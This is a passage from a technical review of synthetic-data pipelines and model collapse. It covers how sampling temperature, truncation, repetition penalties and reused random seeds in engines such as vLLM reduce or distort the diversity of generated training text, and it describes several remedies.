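where the first term on the right is the average over contexts, and V measures how much the distributions differ from one context to another. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at T = 0.1 on 200 passages, the average within contexts was 0.90 and V was 0.88, which leaves 0.02 for the text. Almost every choice was close to certain, but different passages led to different choices.

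*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) illustrates the same problem with two forests of 50 species each. In one forest every plot contains all 50 species, and in the other each plot contains only one. A diversity measure taken over the whole forest gives the same result for both. Likewise, a dataset can contain many different words even though the model would give nearly the same answer every time it was given a particular prompt. Detecting this requires sampling the same prompt several times.

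### How the amount of text changes the answer

After nine rounds at T = 1, GPT-2's vocabulary had grown or shrunk depending on the length of text measured. The first 250 words contained about a fifth more word types than at round 0. At 3,000 words, the difference had almost disappeared. At 13,000 words there were 24% fewer types, and at full length (about 50,000 to 70,000 words) there were 43% fewer.

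In a short passage, the number of different words depends mostly on how often common words such as "the" and "of" repeat. Rare words appear too seldom for their loss to show except in a long text. A score that averages over short passages can therefore rise throughout a collapse. In Srivastava's runs, the share of different words in windows of 100 words rose from 75% to 84% while the full vocabulary shrank by 43%.

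*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar rise, from 89% to 98%, after ten rounds of self-training on GPT-2. The sentences' grammatical trees also became 45% deeper on average. But question marks fell by 92%, passive constructions by 56% and subjunctives by 53%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. A control run on fresh human text showed no such pattern. Individual features changed less consistently across models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, question marks rose by 44%, though passives again fell by half.

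The sampler probably contributed to the rise in Liu's word score. Liu sampled at T = 0.9 with top-p 0.95, top-k 50 and a repetition penalty of 1.1. In Srivastava's experiment, training at T = 0.9 without a penalty lowered all four entropies, and Liu's truncation should have narrowed the text further. A repetition penalty counteracts that narrowing, but it cannot be the only cause of such a rise, since Srivastava's window score also rose at T = 1 with no penalty.

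Counting phrases instead of words can also change the result. At T = 1, the shares of unique two-word and three-word sequences, the share of repeated four-word sequences and self-BLEU all moved by less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though perplexity was 3.8 times worse. The most common three-word sequences became more dominant, while the most common single words became less dominant. One cause was loops such as "haydn haydn haydn", which add little to the count of any common word but a lot to the count of one phrase.

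For a Chinese GPT-2, even whether collision entropy rose or fell depended on the unit counted. At T = 1.1 and above, the model's output drifted from Chinese characters into fragments of Latin script. Collision entropy then fell when measured over characters but rose when measured over the model's own tokens, by 3.6 bits at T = 1.1. Measuring it over Chinese characters alone became meaningless, because only 397 were left at T = 1.25.

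### Ten settings and an inherited penalty

Srivastava also compared top-p at 0.8 with pure sampling, using three seeds in each of ten settings that varied the language, model and fine-tuning method. The table shows collision entropy for six of the settings, with a second row for the one that looked like an exception. The last column compares 13,000 words (or characters) from rounds 0 and 9.

| Setting | Round 0 | Round 9, top-p 0.8 | Round 9, pure sampling | Change in types, top-p 0.8 / pure |
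|---|---|---|---|---|
| English GPT-2 | 6.85 bits | 5.62 | 7.48 | −89% / −29% |
| English GPT-2, LoRA | 6.97 | 5.02 | 8.07 | −92% / +46% |
| German GPT-2 | 7.51 | 5.67 | 7.65 | −92% / −32% |
| Hindi GPT-2 | 7.26 | 5.07 | 7.10 | −91% / −35% |
| Chinese GPT-2 (characters) | 8.20 | 6.28 | 7.02 | −78% / −58% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, penalty 1.1 | 7.62 | 8.13 | 9.82 | −59% / +36% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, no penalty | 6.57 | 5.54 | 6.68 | −86% / −26% |

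In all ten settings, every run trained on truncated text ended less diverse than every run trained on pure samples. This held at all nine orders of the diversity measure, from 0 to infinity, so the choice of order did not change the result. The median gap was 1.75 bits. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 with truncation, and by a factor of at most 4.7 without it.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct seemed to be an exception, because truncated training raised its collision entropy above the starting value. The model still lost 59% of its word types, and its perplexity was 22 times worse. Srivastava traced the rise in entropy to the settings file distributed with the model, which contains a repetition penalty of 1.1. The sampling software silently applied this penalty to all the training text and measurements.

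When Srivastava repeated the runs without the penalty, the exception disappeared. Collision entropy fell by about one bit, and the loss of word types grew to 86%. Perplexity rose 11-fold without the penalty, compared with 22-fold with it. The difference was larger with top-p at 0.6, where perplexity rose 2.2-fold without the penalty and 16-fold with it. The penalty had made the text look more varied but the models worse, much as a stronger penalty did in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues.

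### Adding a tenth of human text

In another English experiment, Srivastava mixed 10% human text into each round's training data and sampled the rest with top-p at 0.95. Held-out perplexity rose from 50 to 82, a factor of 1.6. With top-p at 0.8 and no human text, it rose to 2,189, a factor of 43.5.

Those two runs differ in truncation as well as in human text. The earlier sweep, which started from the same model, is a closer comparison. In that sweep, top-p at 0.95 without human text raised perplexity to 437, 8.7 times its starting value. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the human text. But the mixed run also had more training steps, because Srivastava added the human text to the synthetic text instead of replacing some of it, and made two passes over the larger dataset.

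A small share of human text may also help less when it differs from the text that the model will have to predict. In one experiment, Srivastava paused recursive runs at round 1, 3, 5 or 8 and continued two copies of each, one with human text as about a quarter of its training data. In one version, this text came from the second half of the novel whose first half served as the test. Adding it at round 8 reduced final perplexity to 3% of the untreated copy's, while adding the King James Bible reduced it to 19%. At round 1, the novel reduced perplexity to 73% of the untreated copy's, but the Bible raised it to 115%.

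### When a change in diversity means damage

The split between richness and evenness appeared in GPT-2 under pure sampling while perplexity got worse, but it also appears in healthy training, so it is not a reliable warning sign by itself. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text from the five books, perplexity on *Persuasion* improved to 0.6 times its starting value, but the number of word types fell by about 36% at 13,000 words while min-entropy rose by 0.43 bits. A model's vocabulary should change when its training moves from general web text to a few novels.

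A controlled test of fifteen models confirmed the problem. Five trained on their own samples at T = 1, five trained on human text for the same number of steps, and five did not train at all. Srivastava's alarm went off if richness (in bits) or min-entropy changed by more than one bit, or if the two moved in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each. It flagged all five self-trained models, but also all five human-trained models. The one-bit criterion alone raised no false alarms but missed two of the self-trained models.

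A single measure can also improve when there is no recovery. With top-p at 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but the factor by which perplexity worsened grew from 11.6 to 37.3.

The size of a change is more informative than its direction. Srivastava tried to identify degraded models from 660 texts across 16 settings, counting a model as degraded if its perplexity had at least doubled. The size of the change in richness scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But the number of training rounds alone scored 0.91.

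Much of the apparent ability of diversity changes to identify degraded runs may also come from differences between decoding rules. In a test on a small Pythia model, Srivastava kept the training recipe the same and changed only the sampler. Degraded runs showed a larger change in diversity than healthy ones in all 30 comparisons between different samplers, but in only four of six comparisons within pure sampling. The number of runs classed as degraded also depended on the test book, with 11 of the 15 Pythia runs degraded on *Sense and Sensibility* and all 15 on *Moby-Dick*.

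A diversity score therefore needs a measure of quality beside it. Srivastava recommends reporting several orders at a stated text length, together with an independent quality measure. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts variety only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Such a score would give no credit for the Chinese model's Latin fragments if the quality test rejected them.

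The score also needs a target, because more variety is not always better. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's collision probability by that of the human answers it should imitate. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means too little variety. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, where they scored similarity instead of exact matches, some models started above 1 and others below it, and both groups moved towards 1.

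They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that fits human text well enough must have roughly the right amount of variety, but the bound is loose when there are many possible outcomes. A divergence of 0.01 (in natural logarithms) still allows a gap of 0.1, more than ten times the collision probability of the words in GPT-2's text. A model can also have the right amount of variety without fitting human text. If people answer yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and a model answers no 80% of the time, their collision probabilities are identical.

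## How reused random seeds produce repetition that looks like collapse

Temperature and truncation narrow text by changing token probabilities, but reusing random numbers during sampling can also narrow a dataset, even if the probabilities stay the same. In some recursive training runs, Liu and Han found that most of the repetition arose because the software used the same random numbers for every text and again in every round.

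### How vLLM draws a token

Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiments.

Liu and Han generated text with vLLM, a widely used inference engine (a program that runs a trained model on many prompts at once). At every step, vLLM draws a random number q_i for each token in the vocabulary and writes the token with the largest ratio

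p_i / q_i

The q_i come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which describes waiting times for random events. Dividing q_i by p_i gives a waiting time with a mean of 1/p_i, so the token with the shortest wait has the largest ratio p_i/q_i. If the waiting times are independent, token i has the shortest one with probability exactly p_i. This is equivalent to the Gumbel method described earlier, because −log q_i follows the Gumbel distribution. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, vLLM uses this method for speed, because PyTorch's standard sampling function forces the CPU and GPU to wait for each other.

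Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and two different prompts share the same draws:

| Token | Draw | Probability after "The ferry sailed" | Ratio | Probability after "The singer retired" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| from | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| after | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Both texts continue with "in", although it is not the most likely token for either prompt. Using shared draws instead of separate ones raises the chance that both continue with "in" from 5% to 17%, and the chance that they match on any token from 31% to 62%.

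Each text is still a valid sample. Over all possible draws, "in" follows "The ferry sailed" exactly 25% of the time, so nobody could detect the shared seed from a single text. The texts are like several bets on heads in the same coin toss, where each bet has fair odds but all of them win or lose together.

### One seed for a whole batch

In vLLM, prompts share random numbers when a user puts a seed in the sampling settings and applies those settings to a whole list of prompts. Each prompt gets its own random number generator, but they all start from the same seed. The fifth token of every text, for example, is then sampled with the same random numbers, whatever the prompt. Without a seed, vLLM normally draws separate numbers for each prompt.

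The effect appeared before any training. Liu and Han sampled StableLM-2-1.6B, an open model from Stability AI, with one seed for all prompts, and 9% of the texts began with the same three words as another text. With a separate seed for each prompt, none did. At one position, where the shared seed produced an extremely small random draw, 262 of 800 texts contained the token "in". Based on the token's frequency at other positions, about five would be expected.

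Liu and Han also reconstructed the random draws from the seed and used them to predict the tokens in 24 texts from each of two models. They correctly predicted about 98% of all tokens and at least 97% of the tokens that the model had not ranked first. With draws from a different seed, they correctly predicted only 4% of the tokens not ranked first.

### Replaying the seed after fine-tuning

Liu and Han then tested the effect of reusing one round's random draws in the next. They used the training loop described at the start of this report, with 2,100 generated texts in each round, and compared four ways of choosing seeds. The table gives the share of unique four-word sequences across 800 texts, at round 0 and after three rounds.

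| Seed rule | Shared by all prompts | Same in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Shared but changed | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One per prompt, replayed | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| One per prompt, changed | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when the draws were both shared and replayed. Liu and Han explain this with a simple model of a single token. Suppose a token has probability p at the same position in every text, and its shared draw is x. Averaged over the draws of the other tokens, the share of texts that contain it at that position is

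w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

When p = 0.25 and x = 0.1, the token appears in 74% of the texts. If the next model learned this share perfectly, it would give the token a probability of 0.74. The same draw would then put the token in 97% of the next round's texts and 99.6% of those in the round after. With a new draw each round, the expected share is p, so the token has no steady advantage. With a separate seed for each prompt, x differs between texts and the share stays close to p, even if the seeds are reused.

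Real fine-tuning closes only part of the gap between p and w. The token still gains in every round if its draw is below p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p). For a token with 25% probability, this threshold is 0.46, and 37% of draws fall below it. For a token with 1% probability, it is 0.047, and fewer than 5% of draws fall below it.

Changing the shared seed in every round removes the steady advantage but leaves large random swings. In the model, the variance for unlikely tokens is about a thousand times what 2,100 independent samples would give, so a phrase can still spread by luck. After eight rounds with a new shared seed each time, one phrase appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's texts, and another in 30% of the texts from Nvidia's Minitron-4B.

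The theory does not explain why some models are more vulnerable than others. In one test, 13 models trained on a common pool of their texts, and those whose texts shared the most openings at round 0 tended to keep the most diversity. The theory would predict the opposite if all the models responded equally to fine-tuning.

### Seven affected models

Liu and Han ran the loop on eight models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Seven of them, from five model families, lost most of their diversity with a shared, replayed seed. The last column gives the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 Large. A sharp rise in perplexity can indicate incoherence.

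| Model | Unique four-word sequences after three rounds, shared and replayed seed | The same, with a new seed per prompt | Perplexity of generated text with a new seed per prompt, round 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-3B | 0.045 | 1.000 | 114 → 196 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.070 | 0.996 | 104 → 319 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.099 | 0.999 | 133 → 257 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.157 | 0.999 | 94 → 145 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.280 | 0.992 | 85 → 300 |
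| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.285 | 0.981 | 125 → 325 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.377 | 0.999 | 79 → 117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.969 | 0.999 | 111 → 211 |

The StableLM figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from separate runs on different hardware. Most of these results come from a single run per model and seed rule, but Liu and Han retested three models with a second seed and found the same contrast.

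Granite and the two Qwen models became incoherent even without replay. By the third round, 93% of Granite's texts contained a long run of symbols, and the Qwen models drifted into word lists and switched between languages. As with GPT-2 under pure sampling, the diversity score did not reflect this. Liu and Han did not test whether their training recipe or prompts caused the incoherence. The two penalties on repeated tokens may have contributed, since such a penalty made the models worse in Srivastava's experiment.

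### A phrase that stays in the weights

With the replayed seed, StableLM-2-1.6B came to repeat the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions". It appeared in 2 of 800 texts at round 0, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The phrase was not in any of the prompts or in any round 0 text sampled with separate seeds. Liu and Han's quality filter could not stop it from spreading because the filter evaluated each text on its own.

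To find out how much of the damage was in the model itself, Liu and Han retrained the round 3 model and sampled it with a separate seed for each prompt. The share of unique four-word sequences rose from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts. Much of the measured loss therefore came from reusing the same random draws during sampling, but switching to separate seeds afterwards did not undo what the model had learned.

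Repetition can also spread to text generated without the replayed seed. In one run with StableLM-3B, only 30% of prompts used that seed. After three rounds, the share of unique four-word sequences was 0.37 in the text from those prompts and 0.98 in the rest. Two rounds later, the share in the rest had fallen to 0.83, because the model generating both groups was trained on text pooled from both.

### Why the effect disappears at T = 0.7

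At T = 0.7, replaying the seed made almost no difference to the two StableLM models, the only models Liu and Han tested at this temperature. Over six rounds with separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B's share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.991 to 0.916, and the run with the replayed seed ended within 0.02 of that. The text narrowed slowly in both runs, as expected from repeated low-temperature sampling.

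In an appendix, Liu and Han suggest that a low temperature leaves fewer tokens with a moderate probability in many unrelated contexts. These are the tokens that a small shared draw can put into many texts at once. The ferry example fits this explanation. At T = 1, "whale" has a probability of 4%, and a draw of 0.1 raises its share to about 9%. At T = 0.7, its probability is below 2%, and the same draw lowers its share to less than 0.4%. They did not test the explanation directly.

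### Which earlier results are in doubt

Theory predicts a gradual loss of diversity over rounds of training, but some experiments have reported repeated phrases within ten rounds. Reusing a random seed could explain part of that difference, though Liu and Han checked only one published pipeline for reused seeds.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues used that pipeline to repeatedly fine-tune Google's Gemma 2 models on a dataset of instructions and answers. The models got worse at predicting real data when each round's data replaced the old data, but remained stable when the data accumulated. Their sampling script sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requests 64 texts for each, all with one seed. vLLM varies the seed among the 64 texts for one prompt, but every prompt gets the same 64 seeds. When Liu and Han ran this call on a small substitute model,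 using the version of vLLM that the pipeline specifies, the 4,096 outputs contained only 64 different texts, each appearing 64 times.

The public data for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model show a similar pattern. One file from the second round has 12,531 rows but only 907 different texts, and three quarters of the rows are texts that each occur 54 to 60 times. This file comes from the runs that accumulated data, where Kazdan and colleagues found no collapse. The copies therefore did not create a false collapse there, but each round added far fewer new texts than rows. If the runs that replaced the data contained similar copies, these may have made the decline steeper. Other evidence also supports the general conclusion that accumulating data helps, including simulations by Kazdan and colleagues that use simple statistical distributions instead of language models.

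Several results described earlier are unlikely to depend on a replayed seed. Standard beam search and greedy decoding use no random draws, so the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment and in Drayson and colleagues' greedy runs must have another cause. Drayson and colleagues also measured diversity within each text, while shared draws mainly make different texts resemble each other. Guo and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.7 or below, where Liu and Han found no effect. In Srivastava's grid, replay should have affected pure sampling at least as much as mild truncation, but pure sampling lost much less vocabulary.

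Results from temperatures between 0.7 and 1 are harder to judge. Briesch and colleagues sampled at 0.8, and Dohmatob and colleagues sampled Llama 2 at 0.9. If their software shared and repeated its random draws, this replay could have contributed to their results, though repeatedly sampling below temperature 1 would also narrow the text. The mathematical results are unaffected because they assume independent samples.

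### A separate seed for each text

The remedy is to give every prompt its own seed, calculated from a master seed, the round and the prompt's number. Liu and Han use

seed = 1,000,000 × master seed + 100,000 × round + prompt number

With a master seed of 42, prompt 17 in round 3 gets the seed 42,300,017. Anyone who knows the master seed can recreate all the others, so the experiment remains repeatable. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* describes a ready-made tool for this, which mixes a master seed with counters to produce generators that are almost certainly independent.

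Liu and Han recommend checking whether an existing pipeline uses one seed for a whole batch and whether the seed changes between rounds. Another check is to count how many texts from different prompts begin with the same words, and to compare that number with the count from a sample drawn using separate seeds.

Default seeding depends on the engine. Hugging Face's standard generation function draws independently for each text in a batch. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives the engine's default general seed as 0, so the same draws can return when a program runs again. This normally does no harm, because different prompts still get different draws. SGLang has an optional mode for repeatable output. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives that mode's default sampling seed as 42 and recommends supplying different seeds to get varied answers to the same prompt.

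Prompts can share random draws even when no seed is set. On one type of AMD graphics processor (gfx1250), vLLM's current code can use a single set of draws for all prompts in a batch if none has a seed and neither top-k nor top-p is active. Pure sampling would then produce texts that depend on each other. Giving each prompt its own seed also avoids this problem.

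## Sampling settings in real data pipelines, and ways to keep the tail

A separate seed for each text prevents accidental copies, but it cannot produce text that the prompts and decoding settings exclude. Decoding settings differ widely across published pipelines, and some pipelines generate prompts with one setting and answers with a much narrower one.

### Wide settings for prompts, narrow ones for answers

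In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), LLaMA-65b, an early open model from Meta, produces its own training data in three steps. It first writes instructions at T = 1 and top-p 0.98. It then answers them at T = 0.5 and top-p 0.9, guided by written principles and worked examples. After training on those answers, it writes longer answers to the same instructions at T = 0.3 and top-p 0.7, with a repetition penalty.

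The ferry example shows how much these settings differ. With the first, all six tokens remain and their probabilities stay the same. With the second, if temperature is applied before top-p, only "fog" and "wind" remain, at 0.86 and 0.14, and the entropy falls from 2.05 to 0.58 bits. With the third, cooling gives "fog" 94% of the probability, so top-p removes every other token and the rule becomes greedy decoding. The paper's list of settings doesn't include reasons for these choices.

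*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) explains its choice of temperature. Its models are trained on private user instructions, then sampled at T = 1 and top-p 0.95 to generate synthetic replacements. The temperature follows earlier work, and a preliminary trial at T = 0.7 had clearly lowered the MAUVE score, meaning that the synthetic instructions resembled the real ones less.

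Other teams sample at higher temperatures or cannot set the temperature at all. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used T = 1.5 to encourage varied text and relied on a filter to remove errors. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, whose interface did not let users set temperature or top-p at the time.

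| Pipeline | Prompts | Answers or other text |
|---|---|---|
| *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* | T = 1, p = 0.98 | T = 0.5, p = 0.9; longer answers at T = 0.3, p = 0.7 |
| *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* | T = 1, p = 0.95 | T = 0.7, p = 1 for the finished model's replies |
| Liu and Han | Openings of Wikipedia paragraphs | T = 1, p = 0.95, two repetition penalties |
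| Zhang and colleagues (Qwen3-30B-Instruct) | Programming-contest problems | T = 1.6, k = 20, p = 0.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Existing descriptions of symptoms | T = 1.5 |
| Lingo and Chhajer | Written by software, different for each batch | The provider's default |

One likely reason for sampling prompts broadly but answers narrowly is that a dataset needs many different questions but only one good answer to each. Such a dataset can cover many subjects and still teach only one way of answering each question, as Srivastava's measurements at T = 0.1 illustrated.

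The prompt-writing step matters most when nothing else varies. *Magpie* (2024) has a chat model write the user's questions. Chat models read a conversation with markers around each turn, and the pipeline supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with something a user might ask, such as which material to use for building a nest. Since every request is identical, all the variety in the questions comes from random sampling, and any truncation during sampling removes possible questions.

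### What a higher temperature brings back

In theory, raising the temperature can exactly undo the effect of earlier low-temperature sampling. If a student has perfectly learned text sampled at T = 0.7, sampling from it at 1/0.7, or about 1.43, recovers the teacher's original distribution. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) found that the best temperature for sampling several solutions and taking a vote rose after the model trained on its own reasoning. It was 0.7 before training and 1.2 afterwards, the best of four values tried on two benchmarks. The paper attributes the increase to the lower entropy of the model's output after training.

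Changing the temperature cannot restore a token that truncation has removed, or correct a model that has learned the wrong proportions. The second problem seems to be common. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training text of three open models. They compared the real continuations, two to four tokens long, with the ones the models wrote.

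Most prefixes have only one recorded continuation, so Wu and Farnia could not measure entropy prefix by prefix. Instead they turned every prefix and continuation into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They computed one entropy from the similarities between whole examples and another from the similarities between prefixes alone, and subtracted:

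H(continuation given prefix) = H(prefix and continuation) − H(prefix)

The table gives the exponential of this difference for 20,000 examples, which works as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

| Model | Training text | Pure sampling | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

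Even pure sampling produced text that was 8% to 12% less varied than the training text. Top-p widened the gap, but roughly 70% to 80% of it was present without truncation. A simple word count gave the same ranking. Mentions of countries in OLMo's training text were as varied as an even spread over 54 countries. The equivalent number was 42 with pure sampling, 37 with top-p and 27 with greedy decoding, where the United Kingdom and the United States made up 40% of mentions. Newer and larger models also showed the gap, which was 12% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3.

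Longer prompts narrowed the gap. For 64-token continuations, pure sampling fell 6% to 11% short with eight-token prefixes and 4% to 5% short with 32-token prefixes. Pipelines with long, specific prompts should therefore lose less than the main table suggests.

These results are consistent with GPT-2's high n-gram diversity under pure sampling, because a model can generate too many stray tokens and still name too few countries.

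Wu and Farnia then raised OLMo's temperature to about 1.9, the point at which its entropy matched that of the training text. The share of the output that fell within the range of real continuations dropped to 93%. The output was also harder for an independent language model to predict than the real continuations were, with an average loss of 4.94 against 4.68. The higher temperature gave the model the right amount of variety, but some of that variety came from text unlike the real continuations.

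### Why heat goes to the wrong tokens

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) explains this in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible as human text, and recall is the share of human text that the model's output covers. More entropy does not guarantee more recall, because a model that writes random tokens has very high entropy but covers almost nothing that people write.

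Raising the temperature to keep the tail is difficult because only a few tokens are acceptable at most positions. Verine and colleagues used a strong model to estimate how few. They found that 0.03% of the vocabulary covered 90% of the probability in programming solutions, compared with 3.9% in stories. A softmax model gives the unacceptable tokens small probabilities too, and raising the temperature multiplies these the most.

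A simplified version of their theoretical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 20 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are acceptable and should be equally likely. At one position, the model gives ten of those 20 a combined probability of 10% instead of 50%. At another, it gives all 20 the same probability but spreads 2% of the total evenly over the 49,980 unacceptable tokens.

| Temperature | Neglected acceptable tokens (should be 50%) | Unacceptable tokens (should be 0%) |
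|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 50% |

At T = 1.5, the neglected tokens are still far below their proper share, and half of the draws at the other position are errors. A text with ten positions like that one would be error-free 82% of the time at T = 1, but only about 0.1% of the time at T = 1.5. Real leaks are less even than in this example, and truncation can remove most of them, as in Apple's recipe for self-distillation.

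In the experiments, recall on a simple arithmetic task rose with temperature and then fell to zero. On stories and contest programs, recall rose little or not at all before falling. Lower temperatures raised precision in nearly every test and always lowered recall.

### When the number of samples matters more

Temperature can also have little effect. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) used Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, to generate substitutes for private Reddit posts about financial hardship. They tried five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and four dataset sizes from 200 to 2,000 texts, and trained a small BERT model on each dataset to predict words in real posts.

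The size of the dataset dominated. Accuracy was about 12% with 200 texts and mostly between 33% and 39% with 2,000, at every temperature. At the largest size, one of the three runs did improve with heat, from 35.0% at T = 0.2 to 39.5% at T = 1.2. Temperature mainly changed how much the texts overlapped. With 2,000 texts, the average self-BLEU was 0.35 at T = 0.2 and 0.29 at T = 1.2. (Self-BLEU also rises with the size of the dataset, in part because each text has more others to match.)

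Ma and Rajtmajer suggest that Phi-4 is insensitive to temperature because Microsoft optimised it for reasoning. Two features of their pipeline could also explain the result. Each text starts from a different real post, so much of the variety does not depend on how the model samples. A filter also discards the texts that a model trained on the synthetic data predicts most easily, which should remove some of the blandness that a low temperature causes. The datasets were also very small, at 200 to 2,000 texts. In the memorising learner described earlier, lowering the temperature raised the error more, relative to the error on uncut data, as the dataset grew.

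### Different prompts, seeds and contexts

Changing the prompt changes the distribution the model draws from, which can add variety without making unlikely tokens more likely. The same study by Ma and Rajtmajer compared their method, which starts from real texts, with one that uses broad requests, such as asking for a passage in the voice of somebody who cannot afford basic necessities. With Phi-4 and no formal privacy limit, the broad requests gave a self-BLEU of 0.56, while starting from real posts gave 0.18. Accuracy on real posts rose from 29.4% to 33.2%. On medical abstracts, self-BLEU fell from 0.51 to 0.27 but accuracy hardly changed (32.4% against 32.9%), so the extra variety did not always help.

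This approach restores subjects and details that the model would seldom choose by itself. But it requires a collection of real texts, and the output can reveal them. When a model was trained on 2,000 unfiltered texts generated by Phi-4, one standard attack could perfectly distinguish posts in the private data from other posts. Filtering brought the attack close to chance but left only 702 of the texts.

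Conversation is another way to vary the context. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trains open models to adopt a persona, such as a sarcastic assistant or one devoted to human flourishing. Part of the training data is the model's reflections on its own character, written in response to ten prompts, one of which asks for a long encyclopaedia-style biography of the assistant. The model answers each prompt 1,000 times, so two responses picked at random answer the same prompt one time in ten.

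The pipeline adds 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which the model plays both sides. Each turn becomes part of the prompt for the next, so small early differences can lead to quite different conversations. In one, a pair of sarcastic models discussed in detail how to watch paint dry. Maiya and colleagues found the prose in these transcripts far more varied than in the reflections, and report that including them improved the trained model's writing and made model collapse less severe. They describe this as an observation and give no diversity score. The main drawback is the computation required, though the method also gives less control over the subject.

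Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, try to get the effect of many prompts from one. They found that ten differently worded instructions about the same example produced nearly the same internal state halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, so they kept one instruction and slightly changed that state for each new text. Starting from 100 real yes-or-no questions, they generated synthetic data this way and trained a small Qwen model on it. The model reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 64.2% using ordinary temperature sampling and 62.5% with no synthetic data. The method requires direct access to the model's internal state, which most commercial interfaces do not provide. Higher accuracy is also only indirect evidence of more variety.

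### Stated probabilities and a memory of earlier output

A model that receives the same request in separate conversations has no access to its earlier outputs. Lingo and Chhajer asked gpt-5-mini for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated the request 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 8% for story prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

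In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability in words or numbers. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, and the user can use the stated probabilities to choose less obvious answers. Lingo and Chhajer adapted this into a filter. They had gpt-5-mini estimate the chance that another language model would produce the same idea, and their software discarded ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.

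The probability filter alone reduced near-duplicates among the packaging ideas from 5.6% to 3.2%, averaged over three runs without it and two with it. The probability estimates had almost no correlation (−0.065) with how far an idea lay from the average idea. In the full system, a separate duplicate check accounts for all 50 rejections among 1,000 packaging ideas, so the probability filter seems to have removed nothing at its standard setting. Any benefit in that system must have come from how the request for probabilities changed the model's writing.

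The duplicate check stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects a new one if its cosine similarity to any stored idea is above 0.85. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and 1 means the same direction.) Near-duplicates fell to zero in all three subjects, but this is almost true by definition because the near-duplicate score counts pairs above the same threshold. The result also held for packaging under a second embedding model, although by that measure only 0.8% of the unfiltered ideas were duplicates to begin with.

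Feeding the memory back into the prompt changes what the model writes. Each request listed the ten latest ideas, a few ideas from overcrowded areas, and the categories with the fewest ideas. It also included one of four changing instructions, such as to imagine a packaging designer from aerospace. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of packaging ideas that the duplicate check rejected fell from 30% to 11%. The whole system cost about 50 cents per 1,000 candidates.

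Such a memory restores breadth but not natural frequencies. If 30% of real exam questions in a course were about cell division, a strict check might still allow only a few of them. A strict check can also leave too little data. When Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier on exam questions from five categories, the standard threshold left 54 training examples and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on each class) of 12.7%. A looser threshold of 0.90 left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%.

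### Training the writer to cover more

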